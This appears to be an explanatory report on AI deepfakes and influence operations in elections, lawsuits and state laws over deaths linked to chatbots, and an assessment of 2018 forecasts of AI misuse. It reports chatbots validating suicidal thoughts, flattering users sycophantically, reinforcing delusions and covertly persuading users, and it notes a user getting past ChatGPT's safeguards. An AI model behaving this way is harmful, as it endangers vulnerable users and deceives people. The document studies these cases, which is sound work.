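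Some of the most successful uses were hardly deceptive. In Indonesia, the Golkar party made a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorses its candidates (NPR, 2024). Suharto's former son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency after a campaign that used AI to draw him as a likeable cartoon. The video could work without anyone believing that Suharto was alive, but Prabowo's victory does not show that it did work.

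American officials had prepared for worse. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact, and many of the laws required labels on synthetic media shortly before a vote. These laws may have deterred some domestic campaigns, but a foreign intelligence service would have ignored the labeling rules.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later AI fakes were common, and many came openly from candidates and their allies. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads with AI-generated material, worth more than $137 million. Its figure for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The project called its estimate "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect. Most of the ads had no disclosure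 that they used AI, according to Raw Story's report on the same count, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

Better detection may account for some of the increase, but it can hardly explain a more than 2,700-fold rise. If most of the money went on airtime, as it usually does in political advertising, the figure indicates the ads' reach better than their production. The campaigns could buy an audience, so they did not need AI to find one.

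One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several AI ads from a conservative non-profit in Texas that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that the practice was largely unregulated and that campaigns that disclosed their use of AI did so voluntarily.

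A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated warnings like those made before the 2024 election. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. After the election, Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

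Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the ads failed. Democrats across the country did better than the polls predicted, and he might have won by more without the ads. Persuasion may not have been the ads' main purpose either. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are for online influencers who already like the candidate. The videos can bring in donations and followers without winning over any local voters.

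The rumours of fraud on Election Day did not depend on AI either. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring group Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts that spread reports of power cuts and faulty voting machines and speculated that someone had caused these problems to keep Republicans from voting. The reports concerned real polling stations, and the users supplied the false explanation. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump told the *New York Times* that he was willing to accept the results.

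Chatbots were a newer route to voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. A survey for political consultants, cited by Xinhua, found that about 40 per cent of respondents had received election details in an AI search summary. The two results are compatible because search engines show summaries whether or not users want them, so summaries could reach far more voters than chatbots do.

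Most of what these voters read was probably accurate. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that AI answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and less often in Spanish. In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, chatbots consistently resisted conspiracy theories about elections. However, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the centre's tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company, so people could still use AI to make fake election images.

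### How influence operations use AI

Unlike campaign ads, influence operations are covert. They are organised attempts to change what a population believes or does, and the best evidence of how they use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish reports on accounts they have closed for abuse.

In June 2025, OpenAI reported that an operation, probably from China, had used ChatGPT to write posts for several social networks and then reply to them, so that they looked like discussions. The operators also had ChatGPT draft performance reviews of their work. That spring, Anthropic reported on a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries and ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. The business used Claude to write for the accounts and to choose when each should like, share or comment on a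 real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

Lohn had expected automation to replace some of the writers. The business that Anthropic caught had also automated part of running the accounts, a job he had thought would still need people. The business still had trouble reaching a large audience.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 found a way around this by using the audiences of existing news outlets. According to Ahmed, its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operation combined misleading news articles and impersonation,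 two of the misuses OpenAI had named in 2019. OpenAI had not said when these misuses would occur, so the seven-year wait does not count against its forecast.

The reports can't show how common such operations are. Each company knows only about the operators it catches among its own users. Operators who download an open model and run it on their own computers don't appear in anyone's report. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and stopping an abuser makes them look good. Independent checks became harder before the midterms as cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners weakened, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

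### Does it change anyone's mind?

Experiments can measure this more directly than elections can. In autumn 2020, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes the results. In the first experiment, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some also saw an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack ad or only the real stories.

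The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, differences that are not statistically significant. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did. This is evidence against the idea that video is especially deceptive. It is less reassuring about disinformation in general, because a written lie deceived about two in five people, and language models have made written lies easier to produce. The deepfakes also date from 2020, and today's are much more realistic.

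In the second experiment, the same people tried to tell real news clips from deepfakes. Only 21 per cent spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made a mild remark about her opponent's tax plan, but 89 per cent spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. A fake has to show something surprising to cause a scandal, but surprising content also makes people suspicious.

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer objections. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI is in conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts could choose their subjects, research them in advance, practise for hours and win bonuses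 of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to how much information the AI could produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. So the ability that worried OpenAI in 2019, producing fluent text in bulk, does help change minds once someone is in a conversation.

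People might not have such conversations in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, but one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

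Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue about basic income, and after five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40 per cent of the group had still never seen a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those users, its effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Users had an average of two or three conversations that touched on the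 subject in eight weeks, and the instructions allowed the chatbot to raise it no more than once in each. A less cautious chatbot could have argued more often, but users might then have noticed.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Their evidence is good, especially because they picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views. But the result leaves more room for harm than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. A company that moved even 1 per cent of a large country's voters could decide a close election.

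### Overstated, or late and hard to measure?

Besides the quiet elections, people who think the threat was overstated can cite Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that a lack of supply never limited misinformation. People look for claims that suit their worldview, and those who want false stories about the other side already have plenty. New stories compete for the same readers, most of whom agree with them anyway. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow, and their forecast held up through the 2024 elections. They limit their argument about supply mainly to polarised countries with close races, where parties of similar strength have already met the demand for such stories.

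The argument is weaker for chatbots. Hackenburg's subjects changed their minds, and Velez's participants moved furthest when a chatbot openly argued against what they already believed, so AI can persuade people who disagree with it. Voters seem to have been protected so far because few of them discuss politics with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, but that habit may change.

Those who think the threat arrived late mainly cite the amount of AI content produced, and the midterms support them on that point. It is harder to say whether the predicted flood came, because forecasters rarely specified what would count as one. Someone could call 220 ads a flood compared with 2024, or a trickle compared with all political advertising in 2026. Researchers are also least likely to discover the most effective covert campaigns, so those are the most likely to be missing from databases.

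AI fakes might do some of their damage without being believed. One person whom NPR interviewed after the 2024 elections described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up". Before the midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported a similar worry among experts, that voters would begin to doubt what was real. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron had foreseen a version of this that they called the "liar's dividend", the benefit to a politician who can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject most of the alarm about AI and elections, accept that this danger is real.

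Experiments in 2020 give some idea of how often people doubt real footage. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed people genuine leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after an election. Half of the Republicans believed it was real, but only 20 per cent of the Democrats did. Partisans were rejecting unwelcome news long before deepfakes, so the whole gap can't be due to AI. To work out how much is, researchers would need to know how many Democrats would have believed the footage before they had heard of deepfakes.

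## How did deaths linked to chatbots reach courts and regulators?

Many people confide in chatbots, and they were doing so before the personal computer existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and used a script to turn them into a reply. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned her mother, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family. The program understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that it was not human. He wrote that "a certain danger lurks there", because he thought the illusion might lead people to trust a machine's judgement.

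His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was blunter. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also attacked psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy, because he believed that no computer should do work that requires respect, understanding and love. That objection was moral and would stand even if automated therapy worked. Weizenbaum foresaw people's attachment to chatbots and the use of chatbots as therapists, but he did not predict suicides, single out minors or give a date.

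The French health technology firm Nabla came closer to the later cases in October 2020, when it tested GPT-3 on a series of medical tasks. In one test, a tester posing as a suicidal patient asked whether to end their life, and GPT-3 replied that it thought they should. Nabla concluded that the model was nowhere near ready for such work, which OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged. But this was a single exchange in an imagined medical service, so it showed that the failure was possible, not how often it would happen or to whom.

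In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which lists 21 risks. One entry warns that people who treat a human-like system as a person may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Another covers bad advice in fields such as medicine and gives Nabla's exchange about suicide as an example. The paper does not combine these risks into a forecast that somebody would grow attached to a chatbot and then die, and it does not identify teenagers as likely victims.

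In February 2023, before anyone had reported a death linked to a chatbot, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italians' data. Replika is a companion chatbot, a product that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The authority cited the risk to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of any real age check.

### From Belgium to Florida

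The next month, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* published the first report. It described a man in his thirties, very anxious about climate change, who had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a character named Eliza on an app called Chai. His widow told the paper that he would still be alive without those conversations. The makers of Chai added a crisis message to the app. No court has ruled on the link, and the public evidence consists of the widow's account and the messages she showed journalists.

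In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide that February. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, the company's chatbot service. Her lawyers later called the case the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company on such claims, in a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

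Garcia's main theory was product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Garcia alleged that the app's human-like manner and lack of age checks were such defects.

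The defendants replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, just as it protects songs and films. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in the app, rather than ideas expressed in it.

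That distinction is easier to apply to some of the alleged defects than to others. A missing age check doesn't involve expressing an idea, but a character's affectionate manner exists only in its words. Conway did not have to resolve this, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. A higher court didn't get the chance to resolve it either, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google reportedly agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement compensated the families but did not establish whether the app had caused any of the deaths.

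One of the other families was that of Juliana Peralta of Colorado, who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). She died in November 2023, before Setzer, but her family didn't sue until almost two years later. The order of the lawsuits therefore doesn't show the order of the deaths, and there may be earlier deaths that nobody has connected with a chatbot.

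### Raine and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, used ChatGPT, a general assistant, rather than a service built for role-play like the one Setzer had used. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against the company. The complaint alleges that the model GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

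Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had technology that could stop a conversation and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but not for self-harm. The claim is relevant because courts in design cases consider whether a safer design was feasible. The comparison is imperfect, since software can check a request for song lyrics against known lyrics, while a remark about death may come from a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger. However, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. If that is correct, the company had detected the danger and failed in how it responded.

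On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In its formal answer that November, the company denied causing the death. It wrote that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides can agree on most of these facts and still disagree about the cause, because the referrals are evidence both that the safeguards worked as designed and that they did not protect him.

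Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. Their central allegation, Fortune (2025) reported, was that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too ready to agree with and flatter users. The first suit to connect a chatbot with a homicide came in December, according to Fortune (2025). Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

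Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss that case or put it on hold for the state one, and he refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported the ruling in April. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's. A jury could find that the same conversations caused one death but not the other.

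On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage the stages the cases share, such as the exchange of evidence, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because theirs was the oldest case and the order paused all of them until a coordinating judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. American courts handle suits over defective drugs and medical implants in the same way.

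The petition lists the features that the plaintiffs consider defects: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest human empathy, excessive agreement, prompts that prolong the conversation and availability at any hour. Weizenbaum's ELIZA also suggested human empathy, but it had hardly any of the other features. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight cases concern deaths, those of two minors aged 16 and 17 and three adults aged 23, 26 and 48.

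Later suits concern a wider range of harms. Families of seven victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that the company failed to notify the police about the alleged attacker. In a similar case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That allegation fits the DeepMind catalogue's entry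 on medical advice better than any of the suicide cases do.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general and that British Columbia sued in September. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the eight states' action with Meta's earlier $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media.

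The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This avoids the hardest part of the families' cases, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation to anyone else. A state that sues over deceptive claims mostly has to prove that the company promised more safety than it delivered.

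Four private suits were filed in San Francisco on the same day as the states' complaints. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 1 December). As of December, no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

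### What regulators require

On 11 September 2025, two weeks after the Raines sued, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm before and after a release, and how they limit use by children. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and they gave users no new protection.

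New York already had a law, which took effect that November. It requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has four main duties:

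- The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide and refers users at risk to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.
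- From July 2027 it must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The office that receives the reports has no power to fine anyone.

The annual report must state how many crisis referrals the chatbot made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret. A company with 50,000 referrals may have more users in distress than a company with 5,000, or it may have more users overall or a more sensitive detector. A company with the best detector would report a high number and look bad. To compare companies, the office would need to know how many people used each product and how many at-risk users the detector missed, but the law does not require companies to report either figure.

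Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and ten impose extra duties towards minors. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise in deciding what to do when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them a crisis number, which is the situation OpenAI describes in its answer to the Raines. Connecticut forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, so an operator may break the law before any such interaction takes place.

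Most of the laws cover only chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition matters because ChatGPT, the subject of most of the lawsuits, is not primarily sold as a companion. McQue reports that technology companies have tried to write the state rules so they exempt some key products. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska leave less room for such exemptions because they apply to any chatbot that simulates human conversation, except for business and other narrow uses.

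New York and California both went further in the autumn. California's September laws require developers to assess the risk to children and submit to an independent audit. They also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New York's law of 28 October bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck points out that several of the categories are broad or undefined. For instance, it is unclear when encouragement becomes flattery. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a court can order a company that breaks it to shut the chatbot down.

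Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against much of this. She thinks legislators are copying age checks, content restrictions and bans that did not work for social media. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and she warns of a patchwork of state rules, with nearly 100 bills introduced so far. The patchwork is real, but the twelve laws already have disclosure and crisis protocols in common, the two measures closest to her own proposals. The coordinated cases suggest a different gap, since three of the five people who died were adults and the strictest rules would not have applied to them.

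Congress has done little. Senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to keep minors off companion chatbots. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Since March 2026, an Australian industry code has required companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages suicide. China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that a human take over a conversation when a user mentions suicide. British law does not fully cover some chatbots.

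Companies made their largest changes while these rules were still pending. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, with alerts to parents if the system detects acute distress, and it later began to estimate users' ages. Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations that November. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of regulation all gave companies reason to make these changes, so nobody can say which of them was responsible.

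### A million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The service had some 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate depends on software that classifies conversations, and OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are rare, small differences in method could change the figure a lot.

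OpenAI's figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, alarming as it is. Suicidal thoughts are common. In a large US government survey for 2023, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's figure is a weekly share, so comparing it with the survey requires a yearly equivalent. That would be 0.15 per cent if the same people appeared every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8 per cent, if different people appeared each week. The survey figure lies between the two, so OpenAI's estimate is compatible with ChatGPT's users being less suicidal than other people, equally suicidal or more suicidal.

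Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Many of those who died would have left records of conversations about their despair. One would therefore expect a few dozen lawsuits even against a harmless product with so many users.

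The same arithmetic does not rule out that ChatGPT causes deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by only 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, spread too thinly across the world to show up in any country's statistics. A 1 per cent reduction would prevent as many deaths and be just as hard to detect.

To find out whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without it. Comparing users with non-users can't show this, because people already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In a survey of 20,847 American adults, published in January 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues found that daily users of generative AI had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Heavy use may make people depressed, depressed people may use AI more, or something else, such as unemployment, may lead to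 both.

A randomised trial would solve this, but deaths are too rare. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about one suicide per group in a year, so they would have to measure suicidal thoughts or attempts instead. They also could not ethically assign anyone to a chatbot that they believed to be dangerous. They could randomly assign users to one of two sets of safeguards, which companies are well placed to do. They could also study sudden changes in access. When Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chat, many teenagers stopped on the same date for a reason unrelated to their mood. If their rate of self-harm then fell or rose compared with that of similar teenagers who had never used the service, this would be much better evidence than any count of users at risk.

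In the largest experiment so far, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2024 and 2025. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and every group used ChatGPT, so this finding has the same weakness as the survey.

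In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a more specific forecast than Weizenbaum's. He and his colleagues later searched the hospital records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. In a 2026 paper, they reported 38 patients whose notes described possible harm from a chatbot, most often worsening delusions. This is too few to suggest an epidemic, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and will have missed cases. The notes also do not establish whether chatbots made these patients worse.

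Researchers can test what chatbots write without having to establish whether a chatbot caused a death. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. The team published its results on the day the Raines sued, and reported that ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions with the highest risk and always answered those with the lowest. All three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. The study tested single questions, but the lawsuits concern conversations that went on for months, and OpenAI had found its safeguards less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's own standard in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up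 from 77 per cent.

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, a clearly larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help some users, but staff supervised Therabot's conversations, and nobody supervises a teenager's conversations with a general assistant.

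Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts and the Belgian widow's belief that her husband would have lived without the chatbot may both be true, because a product can protect many of its users and still contribute to the deaths of a few, as some medicines do. A population study could then find a benefit on average while a jury, after reading one person's messages, correctly found the company liable.

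## How accurate were the early lists of AI threats?

OpenAI's 2019 warning was about machine-written text, and Weizenbaum's was about people who confide in machines. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early list of AI threats, tried to cover every kind of deliberate misuse. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group, a computer security company and OpenAI.

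The list grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Specialists in computer security, AI and robotics gave talks, and small groups then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which defences looked useful, but not on which attacks were likely. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who chaired the workshop, then led the drafting and sent the text to participants and outside experts for comment. The list gives no probabilities for the threats, so nobody can check its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes.

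"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, by February 2023. The limit applies to the technology, so a predicted attack still meets the paper's own test if the means for it existed in 2022 and criminals first used it in 2025.

Brundage and colleagues also considered only cases in which somebody uses or subverts an AI system to harm somebody else. This ruled out accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and harm from competition between people who mean no harm, such as a race in which AI companies neglect safety. They called the indirect and competitive threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them for others to study.

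### Ten threats and what became of them

The report contains 19 scenarios, some with a short story. It describes them as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and says that some might never happen. A scenario that did not come true therefore counts only slightly against the report, and one that did earns less credit than a firm prediction would. The ten threats below come from the scenarios, the stories and the surrounding analysis.

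| What they described | By early 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing: AI writes messages in the style of a victim's real contacts | Researchers had shown that it worked; ChatGPT was three months old | Criminals commonly use AI to write such messages |
| Voice impersonation: synthetic speech passes for a real person | Fraudsters had robbed companies this way since 2019 and had begun on families | The FBI includes it in a yearly count of AI-related scams |
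| Video-call impersonation: a chatbot may "eventually" appear as another person | The FBI had warned of faked job interviews | In 2024 a faked video meeting cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million |
| Discovery of software flaws: AI speeds up the search | Mostly research tools | AI finds serious flaws in widely used software |
| Mass ransomware: a self-updating program locks devices around the world | No such attack | No known attack of that kind and size |
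| Model copying: outsiders reconstruct a company's AI by questioning it | Researchers had done it in experiments | OpenAI has accused a Chinese rival of training on its models' answers |
| Drone swarms: large groups of drones attack together | Israel had reportedly used a swarm in Gaza | Ukraine's army flies small groups that coordinate themselves |
| Surveillance: states automate it to suppress dissent | Police in Xinjiang and Moscow used it | It continues, and Iran uses cameras to enforce its dress code |
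| Fabricated video of leaders | A fake President Zelensky had told Ukrainians to surrender | Common, including in campaign advertisements |
| Personalised election messages: AI targets individuals in swing districts | No well-documented case | In 2024 Indian parties phoned voters by name in cloned voices; a covert version remains undocumented |

Each threat can then be graded on the five points a forecast may cover. "No claim" means the authors wrote nothing specific enough to check. The timing grade depends on whether the technology worked by February 2023.

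| Threat | Occurrence | Timing | Scale | Severity | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | Yes | Just in time | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Voice impersonation | Yes | Right | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Video-call impersonation | Yes | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Discovery of flaws | Yes | Late | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Mass ransomware | No | – | – | – | – |
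| Model copying | Partly | Right | No claim | No claim | Right |
| Drone swarms | Partly | Right | Too high | No claim | No claim |
| Surveillance | Yes | Already happening | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Video of leaders | Yes | Right | No claim | No claim | Right |
| Election messages | Partly | Late | No claim | No claim | Wrong so far |

Six of the ten threats came about and three more did so in part, which is a good record. The list was much less informative about how severe the threats would be. It predicted that attacks in general would become larger and more numerous, but gave nothing to measure for most of the threats. The main exception is the ransomware story, in which a program called WannaLaugh infects hundreds of millions of devices and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each, a total of at least €3 billion. That is the only one of the ten threats that has not occurred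 in any form.

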